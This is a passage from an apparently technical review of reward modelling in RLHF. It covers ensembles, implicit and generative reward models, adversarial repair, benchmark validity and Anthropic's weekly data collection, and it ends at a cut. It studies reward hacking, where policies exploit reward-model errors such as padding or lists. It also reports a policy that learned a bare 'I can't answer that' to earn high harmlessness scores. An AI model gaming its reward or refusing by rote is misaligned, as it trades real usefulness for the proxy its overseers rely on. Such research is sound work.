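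Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all five give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, because one model has badly overrated it. The second has the higher worst-case score, 2.5 against 2, and the higher uncertainty-weighted score with λ at 0.5, 2.5 against 1. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring are both practical forms of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues recommended on theoretical grounds.

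The experiment followed the 2022 design by Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold judge trained on human preferences and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers ran it with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels flipped. In best-of-12,500 sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, neither pessimistic method overoptimised. Their final gold scores were about 30% higher than a single reward model's with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The plain mean still overoptimised when the labels were noisy.

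The fall in the gold score was harder to prevent with PPO. The pessimistic methods delayed and reduced it, but preventing it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the final policy. The ensemble thus let the policy move further from its starting point before the ensemble's reward became unreliable. The ensemble still helped when the proxy reward models had about as many parameters as the policy.

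The five models in an ensemble started from the same language model and learned from the same pairs. They differed only in the random initial weights of the output layer and the order in which they saw the data. Their disagreement can reveal mistakes that depend on these random differences, but not a preference for padding that all five learned from the labels, since they would all give a padded answer a similarly high score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

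Ensembles also multiply the computation needed to train and run the reward model, which was one reason Yang and colleagues looked for a method that needs only one reward model. In their comparison, an ensemble of three improved on ordinary training in every column of the table above, usually by less than regularisation did. Developers can combine the two methods, but adding the second helps only with mistakes that the first misses.

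### Explicit and implicit reward models

DPO needs even less compute, because the policy it trains already defines an implicit reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested whether this implicit model ranks responses as accurately as an explicit one with its own scoring layer. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested it on that dataset and five others.

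The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons between the two on the familiar dataset and more than 90% on the unfamiliar ones. Across five shifted settings, the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. The implicit model did worse both when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles and when a different language model answered the same prompts.

A difference of a few points in accuracy had a large effect on training. The team trained a 2B policy for two more rounds of DPO, in which the policy wrote new answers and a reward model labelled them. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit model. The explicit model produced more than three times the improvement, although the team tested only one small policy on one benchmark.

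An implicit reward model can apparently learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. They are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though the policy behind it never produced a valid route. This is evidence against the popular explanation that the gap between the two kinds of model arises because an implicit model must also learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them.

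The paper's own explanation is that implicit models depend too much on the exact words. Suppose training takes one small step on a pair in which people preferred A to B. If the hidden states stay fixed, an explicit model's score for a new answer C changes in proportion to

> h(C) · (h(A) − h(B))

where h is the hidden state after the prompt and the whole answer, and the dot measures how closely two hidden states align. If C says the same thing as A in other words, their hidden states will usually be similar, and C's score rises too.

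An implicit model scores an answer using the probability of each word in turn, and the probabilities of all possible next words must sum to one. If training makes "Certainly" more likely as the first word, "Sure" and "Of course" have to become less likely. An answer that opens with "Sure" can therefore score lower after training, even though it means the same as the preferred answer. Under simplifying assumptions, including one-word answers, the paper proves that an implicit model performs at chance on words absent from its training answers.

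A small experiment shows how strong the effect can be. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds were perfectly accurate on the original wording, but on paraphrases only the explicit models remained so, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. That is far below chance, so training on the original wording had taught the implicit models to prefer the wrong paraphrases.

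The contrast is milder with ordinary preference data. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on general chat:

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same test with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and programming | 62.1 | 72.0 |

In the last row, implicit models did ten points better on new subjects, contrary to the general view that they generalise worse. The paper leaves the reason to future work. Lin and colleagues hadn't tested mathematics or programming. The advantage isn't general, since both kinds of model scored close to 50% on other subjects after training only on mathematics. On familiar data, one study found a tie and the other a ten-point gap, so details of training probably matter as well.

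For RLHF, the sensitivity to wording is the greater concern. A policy's phrasing changes constantly during training, and a reward model whose judgements reverse with the phrasing would push the policy in arbitrary directions. Explicit models are the safer choice, though they also lost almost nine points under rewording. The paper reports that generative reward models that use the probability of "Yes" as their score behave much like explicit ones.

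### Judges that predict text

A generative reward model doesn't need a new output layer at all. In its simplest form, developers show it a prompt and two answers and train it to predict the letter "A" or "B". Wang and colleagues compared this design with a scalar reward model, using 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs and the same 8B Llama model:

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
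|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Scalar with regularised hidden states | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The plain generative model performed worse than the other design in-distribution but better out-of-distribution, including with a 3B base model. A developer who chose between the two designs by testing them on held-out pairs from the training data would have picked the one that transfers less well.

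Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting a letter after reading two answers discourages overfitting because it is a harder and noisier task. The reason might instead be the same as for hidden-state regularisation, since the generative model keeps its existing output layer. A third possibility is that comparing two answers is easier than scoring each alone. That would help on benchmarks, which always supply a pair, but less in reinforcement learning, where the policy's answer comes without a second one to compare it with. GRAM therefore generates a reference answer for the comparison. It compares the two answers in both orders and averages the results, because such judges tend to favour one position.

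GRAM adds two things to the plain generative model. Before it sees any preference labels, it learns to write both answers in a pair from the prompt alone, which needs no human judgement. Then, while learning the preferences, it treats each label as only 90% certain. This technique is known as label smoothing. If d is the gap between the model's internal scores for "A" and "B", and A is the labelled winner, the loss works out as

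> −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) ) + 0.1 × d

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second penalises wide gaps in reward. The combined loss is lowest when the predicted chance of A is 90%, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. This prevents a single lucky win from pushing the gap as wide as the model's parameters allow.

With both additions, GRAM also beat the plain scalar model in-distribution, but not the regularised one. It also adapted to new tasks with little labelled data. After training on 3,000 comparisons of summaries, it ranked summaries with 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on all 92,000. The unlabelled training stage helped even when its data contained no summaries. In a separate test with 5,000 labelled comparisons, accuracy was 56.5% without this stage, 67.4% when its data left out summaries, and 74.7% when its data contained only summaries.

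The team also ran best-of-n with up to 244 answers and measured quality with a reward model trained on a different dataset. The answers that ordinary reward models chose got worse beyond about 50 answers, while GRAM's did not. This is an advantage for GRAM, but at a low level of optimisation compared with the 2022 experiments, which went up to 60,000 answers.

POLAR, another design from 2025, first learns to tell whether two answers came from the same policy, and later scores an answer by comparing it with a reference. Its first stage needs no votes or labels, whereas WorldPM, discussed earlier, relied on forum votes. But recognising an answer's source is also the shortcut that Verhoeven and colleagues found in ordinary reward models. Whether this helps POLAR depends on the reference answer, because resembling a mediocre reference isn't a sign of quality.

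### Judges that reason before deciding

Other generative reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, as RM-R1 does. DeepSeek-GRM, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, writes a set of principles suited to the request and uses them to criticise the answers. It can repeat this several times for the same answers and combine the verdicts, so a developer can increase accuracy by running the model more times instead of using a larger one.

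Sampling a judge's verdict several times and taking the majority helps when its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. If each verdict on a pair is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of nine is right 73% of the time. But if the judge has a bias that makes it right only 40% of the time on some type of pair, the majority is right 27% of the time. Voting therefore reduces random mistakes but makes consistent ones more frequent, and a policy can learn to exploit those. Ensembles have the same weakness when their members share a bias.

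Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, found that subjects interfere with each other when a reasoning judge is trained on several at once. A 7B judge trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone got 96.4% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs right. Adding programming to the training data lowered this to 94.0%, and adding safety as well lowered it to 92.6%. Another difficulty is that the reward in such training depends only on whether the final verdict is correct, however good or bad the reasoning behind it.

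A method published in October 2026 trains separate specialist models for mathematics, programming and safety. A single student model then writes its own judgements, and the specialist in the relevant subject assesses each word. Training makes a word more likely if the specialist gives it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise. The student therefore gets feedback throughout the reasoning it produces itself.

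The team also had to stop mathematics from dominating training. Mathematics supplied 63% of the words in the student's judgements, compared with 15% for safety, because mathematical checks are long. Giving each subject a fixed share of the total loss raised accuracy by 3.4 points on programming and 2.5 on safety, with almost no change on mathematics.

Across four main benchmarks, the student built on a reasoning model beat the one trained on all subjects together by 2 to 6 points. These results cover the three subjects it had trained on. On other kinds of request the transfer was mixed:

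| Test | Before training | Trained on all subjects together | RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat (RM-Bench) | 59.4 | 58.1 | 61.0 |
| Creative writing, picking the best of several (RMB) | – | 47.0 | 52.3 |
| Creative writing, pairs (RMB) | – | 67.7 | 65.0 |

The specialist training raised the model's chat score by only 1.6 points in total. On creative writing, the better method depends on whether the test involves picking the best of several answers or the better of two. Training a judge to check proofs, programs and refusals evidently does little to help it assess tone or originality.

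### Searching for mistakes and training on them

Adversarial training searches directly for a reward model's mistakes, whereas all the methods so far try to improve the model in general, without identifying where it goes wrong. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search.

To find good answers that the reward model underrates, REFORM starts with a policy trained to give preferred answers. At each step, it picks one of the policy's most likely next words that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, REFORM starts with a policy trained on reversed labels and picks words that raise the reward. It keeps an altered good answer only if it scores below the original bad one, and an altered bad answer only if it scores above the original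 good one. It then adds the corrected pairs to the training data and retrains the reward model.

The search starts with the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, which earlier work found to be the most influential. The extra pairs enlarged the dataset by only about a tenth, while a competing method that recombines existing answers needed eight times the original data.

Pathmanathan and Huang used two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. They tested the corrected reward models on four changes that the search had not been designed to produce: padding an answer, putting harmful words in capitals, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling them. On average, the corrected models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary ones, although they did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0%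 on the other, a loss of three and nine pairs respectively out of 512.

The method can mislabel answers because it assumes that an answer from the well-behaved policy is still good after the search has pushed it towards a low reward. If the search has made the answer worse, the low score was correct, and the "correction" trains the reward model on a wrong label. The team used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check how often the altered answers kept their intended character, and recommends adding human labels in practice.

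The four altered tests are evidence that fixing some mistakes can prevent others. A reward model that has learned to recognise a harmful answer in several forms may have learned something about harm that applies to new forms. But these changes are simple, and a language model applied them without regard to the reward, whereas optimisation pushes a policy towards whatever the corrected model still gets wrong. A better test would be to repeat REFORM's search on the corrected model and see whether it finds fewer mistakes or just different ones. Pathmanathan and Huang don't include this test in their main experiments, and they state that they don't claim universal robustness.

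A rough calculation suggests that fixing most of a reward model's errors may allow only slightly more optimisation. If a reward model badly overrates ten odd types of answer, and each makes up one in 10,000 of the policy's answers, a best-of-1,000 sample has a 63% chance of including at least one. If training removes nine of the ten errors and creates no new ones, the chance falls to about 10%. It returns to 63% at best-of-10,000, which is only 2.3 nats further from the starting model. PPO runs in the ensemble experiments went as far as 150 nats. Best-of-n and PPO distances aren't directly comparable, but 2.3 nats is a small margin on either scale.

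Repairs are more promising if each one teaches a general rule, or if the developer keeps searching for errors and repairing them as the policy changes. But Wolf and colleagues' repeated retraining did not end overoptimisation, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' repairs made other errors worse. Mao and colleagues' prompt-free method is less exposed to this problem because it discourages every cue that works without the prompt, rather than a few named ones, but it can't remove a misleading cue that depends on the prompt.

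### How hard the tests were

The methods look much less alike when set beside the amount of optimisation they have faced:

| Method | Size of reward model | Most optimisation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | 7 million to 1.3 billion | Best-of-12,500; 3,000 steps of PPO, or 6,000 for the largest |
| Regularised hidden states | 2 and 7 billion | Best-of-405; one pass of PPO |
| GRAM | 3 and 8 billion | Best-of-244; PPO |
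| REFORM | 7 billion | Best-of-16; PPO, stopped early |
| Consistent scores within an answer | 2 billion | DPO on the best and worst of eight answers |
| Explicit instead of implicit | 2 billion | Two extra rounds of DPO |
| RM-OPD | 7 billion | None in the main experiments |

Stopping PPO early is sensible, but it ends the run before the reward model's remaining mistakes have had much chance to affect the results. Nearly all of these tests also relied on another model to judge the answers. The exception, the mathematics test by Zhou and colleagues, used known answers and showed a decline at best-of-16.

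The evidence from fixed pairs is more plentiful but narrow. Three of the methods were trained on Unified-Feedback, and most of the studies report results on RewardBench. Some of the gains are too large and consistent to dismiss. For example, the generative model outperformed the scalar one with two sizes of base model and on two outside datasets. Smaller gains are more doubtful, because two runs of one method differed by 3.5 points. If researchers tried ten useless methods once each on a benchmark where results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best would appear to help by about 2.3 points.

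Better data can also improve a reward model as much as a better design. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, an 8B scalar model trained with the ordinary loss on a larger public collection scored 84.7% on RewardBench. When trained on Unified-Feedback, the ordinary scalar model scored 74.1% and GRAM scored 85.1%. The comparison is only approximate because the two base models were different versions of Llama 3. Regularising the model trained on the larger collection raised its score from 84.7% to 87.0%, a gain about a fifth as large as the difference between the two ordinary models.

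## Whether benchmark scores predict the quality of the trained model

Many of the improvements described so far are higher scores on RewardBench. These gains help RLHF only if reward models with higher scores also produce better policies. Researchers can check this by training a policy against each of several reward models and comparing the ranking of the policies with the benchmark's ranking of the reward models. Few do, because each reward model requires a separate training run. Where the two rankings don't match, a higher score shows only that a reward model is better at ranking the benchmark's own answers.

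RewardBench, released in 2024, contains 2,985 prompts from 23 datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The prompts fall into four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model's overall score is the average of its accuracy in the four categories. The ordinary chat category no longer separates good reward models from mediocre ones. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 different language models, and all of them scored between 90% and 95% in that category.

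### Human votes on nine trained policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the first benchmark validated by people's votes on the finished policies. It has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single language model, so a reward model can't do well by recognising which model wrote each response.

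For the validation, the team chose nine reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model picked the best answer to every prompt, the team paired it with a lower-ranked one, and DPO trained a copy of Llama on the pairs. Chatbot Arena users then compared the nine policies and some unmodified models for six days in September 2024, casting 12,190 votes:

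| Reward model | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama) | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, brought no improvement. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which means that users would prefer it to the worst about 56% of the time.

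A reward model's accuracy on the human votes predicted these scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. Using accuracy in the reward model's weakest categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall was almost no help in predicting the scores. Among these strong reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

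Nine reward models are too few to give much confidence in any of these figures. A correlation of 0.77 from nine cases has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and it was among the highest of the many correlations the team calculated. The test was also easy for PPE because PPE's human votes, most of the training prompts and the final judges all came from Chatbot Arena, so there was little distribution shift. Frick and colleagues add that they used a single base model, and that PPO may require different things of a reward model than DPO does.

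The negative result for RewardBench is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems, because all nine reward models came from near the top of its rankings. A benchmark that had a correlation of 0.9 with policy quality across all reward models would have a correlation of only about 0.4 in a group whose scores varied a fifth as much. With nine models, the measured correlation would be negative about 15% of the time even if the true correlation were 0.4.

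NVIDIA's experience fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench to choose the reward model for Nemotron-Cascade. They found that low-scoring reward models typically produced poorly aligned policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily produce the best policy. They blame both the benchmark and random variation in RLHF. If chance differences between training runs are as large as the real differences between reward models, even a perfect benchmark will have a correlation of only 0.71 with the results. As of December 2025, the team saw no consensus on a standard benchmark.

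### Picking answers and training policies

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to be harder and better validated than the original RewardBench. About 70% of the new benchmark's 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, and the team checked that no prompt overlapped with 20 common tests of language models. Overlap could make the benchmark appear to predict performance on those tests just because it shared their questions. In most categories, the reward model must pick one correct answer from four, so guessing scores 25%.

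A new category called Ties has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Some of this drop may come from the new format, in which a model must rate the correct answer above three wrong ones instead of one. The 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM model fell from 95.1% to 76.5%. A model that wins 95.1% of single comparisons would win three independent ones about 86% of the time, so the format could account for about half of that fall. Harder questions probably account for some of the rest. Overfitting to familiar prompts may also have contributed, since scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those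 the RewardBench 2 team trained.

The team then tested the benchmark against the two main uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to questions from seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) had reported a similar link for programming and mathematics. This is good evidence that benchmarks can guide the choice of a reward model for light best-of-n sampling, but little evidence about heavier selection, because best-of-16 moves only 1.8 nats from the starting model.

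For reinforcement learning, the team ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good policies, which averaged roughly the 60.3 that DPO had reached with the same preference data. Part of the reason for the similarity may be that the team reported the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide it if a worse reward model made quality collapse sooner.

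The model that a reward model was built from mattered more than its benchmark score. The policy was a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned by the Allen Institute for AI. Reward models built from Meta's own fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 often failed to improve the policy, even when they scored near the top of the benchmark. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, and advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

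In a simulation for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues had already found that a reward model's accuracy was less closely correlated with the quality of the resulting policy for PPO than for best-of-n. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. The rank correlation between this ratio and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

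If a reward model's errors were just independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine the result and the gold score would never fall. Wen and colleagues found that, among pairings with similar accuracy, the gold score levelled off in some and fell in others, so the errors must have been of different kinds.

### Equal accuracy, different spread

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy also learns from the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures these gaps by reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean across a policy's answers to a prompt.

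Suppose a policy gives four answers equally often, A is truly the best and D the worst, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Narrow | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0125 |

Both are perfectly accurate. In the simplest form of policy gradient training, each answer has an adjustable weight, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight. A training step changes the weight by

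> step size × probability of the answer × (its score − average score)

With a step size of 1, the wide model raises A's weight by 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 and lowers D's by the same amount, which makes A 2.1 times as likely as D. The narrow model makes A only 1.08 times as likely. With a KL penalty, the difference persists however long training lasts. When β is 1, the best policy gives A 20 times as often as D under the wide model and 1.35 times as often under the narrow one.

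A developer can fix this case completely by multiplying the narrow scores by ten, because they are exactly one tenth of the wide ones. Some algorithms rescale automatically, including group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which NVIDIA used. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A's rescaled score is 1.34 under either model. A uniformly narrow spread therefore can't explain why the best reward model on RewardBench didn't produce NVIDIA's best policy.

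Suppose a third reward model scores answers A, B, C and D at 3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The order is the same, and the variance over all four answers is 1.58, slightly more than the wide model's. But if the policy almost never writes A, it learns mostly from B, C and D, whose scores have a hundredth of the variance they have under the wide model. Multiplying every score by ten would widen the gap between B and D, but it would also raise A's score to 30.

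GRPO does better here because it rescales each group separately, so a group without A gets its own small divisor. But a small divisor enlarges every difference. If the gaps of 0.1 are noise, or if B, C and D are equally good, as in the Ties questions, the policy will learn a preference that nobody holds. When a group does include A, A's high score makes the divisor large, and B and D end up only 0.16 apart after rescaling, compared with 1.79 under the wide model.

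*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. So dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. The paper also proves that a reward model that suits one policy can give almost equal scores to the answers another policy usually gives. This might help to explain why the reward model's origin mattered so much in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, although they didn't test this explanation.

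The Princeton researchers then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, using another reward model as the gold judge. They varied how much of each reward model's training data consisted of the policy's own answers. For comparison, they also altered the gold judge so that it ranked answers in the same order but gave them closer scores. They first put all the scores on a common scale so that differences in variance didn't just reflect different units.

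| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Altered gold judge | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model altered to be perfectly accurate but have low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlation is due in large part to that altered model, which the team included because it was accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

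Accuracy mattered more as training went on. The gold reward levelled off sooner with the learned reward models and sometimes fell. Low accuracy limits how good the policy can become, whereas low variance mainly slows training. Benchmarks can also mislead for a reason unrelated to variance. Most of them use answers from other models, and in the table, the trained reward model that did best of the three on such answers was the worst at judging answers from the policy it was supposed to train.

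### Mistakes that do no harm

Some ranking errors make no difference to training, and a few can speed it up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one, training on the true rewards first makes the mediocre answer almost certain. Progress then stalls because the policy hardly ever produces the best answer. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy learns to give the best one without this delay.

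Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. It does not penalise a ranking error if the reward model scores the worse answer below the policy's average, because training will generally make such an answer rarer anyway. They tested it with 13 reward models and four policies of about 1 to 3 billion parameters. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, but no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 with that gain, and some correlations were negative.

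This weak correlation is the strongest evidence against relying on accuracy alone. It can't be explained by the reward models being too similar, because the 13 models covered a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. The team also measured accuracy on the prompts it used for training, which rules out unfamiliar prompts as the cause. The gold judge was again a reward model, but results were similar when a GPT model judged the policies instead.

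Benchmarks predict much better when the reward only marks an answer right or wrong. *PRIME* (2026) tests verifiers, which are models that check solutions to mathematics and engineering problems. Accuracy on its benchmark explained 93.7% of the variation in the quality of trained 8-billion-parameter policies and 92.0% for 14-billion-parameter ones. Two equally accurate verifiers that can only pass or fail an answer can't differ in how far apart they score a good answer and a bad one. This removes one of the main reasons accuracy fails to predict the results of RLHF.

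### What a better test would include

A better benchmark would take its answers from policies that have already trained against a reward model. Wen and colleagues found that sampling from the policy before training didn't consistently improve their predictions. The quality of the compared answers mattered more. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test paired very good answers with middling ones, since a reward model has to tell such answers apart once the policy has improved. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better.

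Including several answers to each prompt would also help a benchmark predict the quality of the trained model. With the total number of answers fixed, Wen and colleagues generally got better predictions from more answers per prompt than from more prompts. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* likewise found that its benchmark, which compares one correct solution with many wrong ones, predicted the results of optimised policies well, while RewardBench predicted them only weakly.

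People should label those answers themselves, because existing labels describe older answers and a model used as the judge may share the reward model's mistakes, as in the experiments with simulated judges. The new labels would still not cover answers that people cannot judge.

Finally, a fair comparison gives every reward model the same optimisation budget, but the choice of budget affects which one performs best. A fixed number of training steps favours reward models with high variance, which move the policy quickly, whereas a fixed KL divergence from the starting policy favours accurate ones, which produced more improvement at the same divergence in the Princeton experiments. A good test would therefore report quality at several points along each run, including some after quality has peaked.

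The human labels for such a test would be fairly cheap. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 800 votes. Ten reward models, each checked at four points in training, would need 32,000 votes, or about $9,600 at the $300 per thousand that Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023. Using expert raters or repeating each training run to average out chance would cost more. The greater obstacle is that each new reward model leads its policy to new answers, which need new labels, so nobody can publish a test that others could run without collecting labels themselves.

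Benchmarks from 2026 come closer to this without abandoning fixed answers:

- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge answers for individual users, and checks its scores against both best-of-n and PPO. It reports a much higher correlation with the resulting policies than other benchmarks achieve.
- *R-Align* (2026) looks at generative reward models and checks their reasoning as well as their verdicts. Across three benchmarks, the accuracy of the verdicts alone had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy quality. On one of them, HelpSteer3, a score that included the reasoning reached 0.947. The accuracies on that benchmark all lay between about 73% and 76%, too narrow a range to predict much.

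Both papers validate their benchmarks with trained policies, but they score reward models on answers chosen in advance. RMGAP, also from 2026, didn't train any policies. A developer can use these scores to rule out bad reward models, but choosing among the good ones still requires training a policy against each and having people compare the results.

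## Evidence from the training of released models

Companies that release language models train policies against their reward models at full scale, and the public then uses the results. But these companies rarely disclose their reward models, the data behind them or how they weight each reward. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide for open-source developers, notes that outsiders lack full access to the data and training details behind early versions of Claude and Llama 2. A new release also usually differs from the previous one in many ways, with no comparison model in which only the reward has changed. The most useful evidence therefore comes from side experiments and from failures that a company chose to explain.

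### New comparisons every week

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) give the fullest early account in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Paid crowdworkers chatted with it and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn.

The team first measured how long a reward model stayed reliable. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one while tracking the other's scores. The two sets of scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher average scores than the other. This test probably understates the problem, because it misses any mistake that both reward models learned from their data.

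Bai and colleagues blamed a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring answers. To fix this, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers roughly every week, then retrained the reward model and the policy. Over about five weeks, they added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 96,000 they already had.

To see why this can work, suppose the better answer in the first batch usually contains a list. The reward model learns to score lists highly, and the policy starts putting one in every answer. In the next batch, sampled from the updated policy, both answers in each pair contain lists, so the reward model can fit the new labels only by learning what separates a good list from a bad one.

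A controlled experiment supports the method. The team trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the first stage of the project, and the other used an equal mix from the first stage, a stage that used best-of-n, and the weekly loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix. Since the number of comparisons was equal, the gain came from the choice of comparisons. The weekly loop may not account for all of the gain, because it supplied only a third of the mix and the team thinks the crowdworkers themselves probably improved during the project.

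The weekly loop didn't make the reward model permanently reliable. The final reward model, trained on all three kinds of data, was right on 74% of test pairs from the first stage, 70% of those from the best-of-n stage and 67% of those from the weekly loop. The later stages produced better answers, which are harder to tell apart. Crowdworkers' ratings of the final policies also didn't match the reward model's predictions, and the team attributes a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

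The labels need not cost much. At the $300 per thousand that Dubois and colleagues paid, 22,000 comparisons would cost $6,600, though holding whole conversations takes longer than judging ready-made pairs. Retraining two large models every week costs far more in computing, and training has to wait for people to respond. Chaudhari and colleagues call the procedure effective but expensive and time-consuming. RLHF also makes a policy's answers less varied, so Anthropic showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

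New labels can't correct mistakes that the labellers share. Anthropic's crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. The reward model's worst error on a separate test was on a question about how US presidential elections work. It scored a fluent answer that gave the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538) much higher than one that admitted not knowing. Researchers had written the bad answer by hand, so it may have been unlike the reward model's training data, but more labels from people who don't check facts wouldn't reliably fix the error.

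The question put to labellers can also leave gaps in the data. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to try to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the more harmful reply. The resulting data included examples of what to avoid but few good replies to harmful requests. One policy learned that it could get a very high harmlessness score with something like "I can't answer that". The team had hoped for replies that explained the problem with the request, and recommended asking labellers to pick the best reply instead.

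### Keeping unfamiliar prompts out

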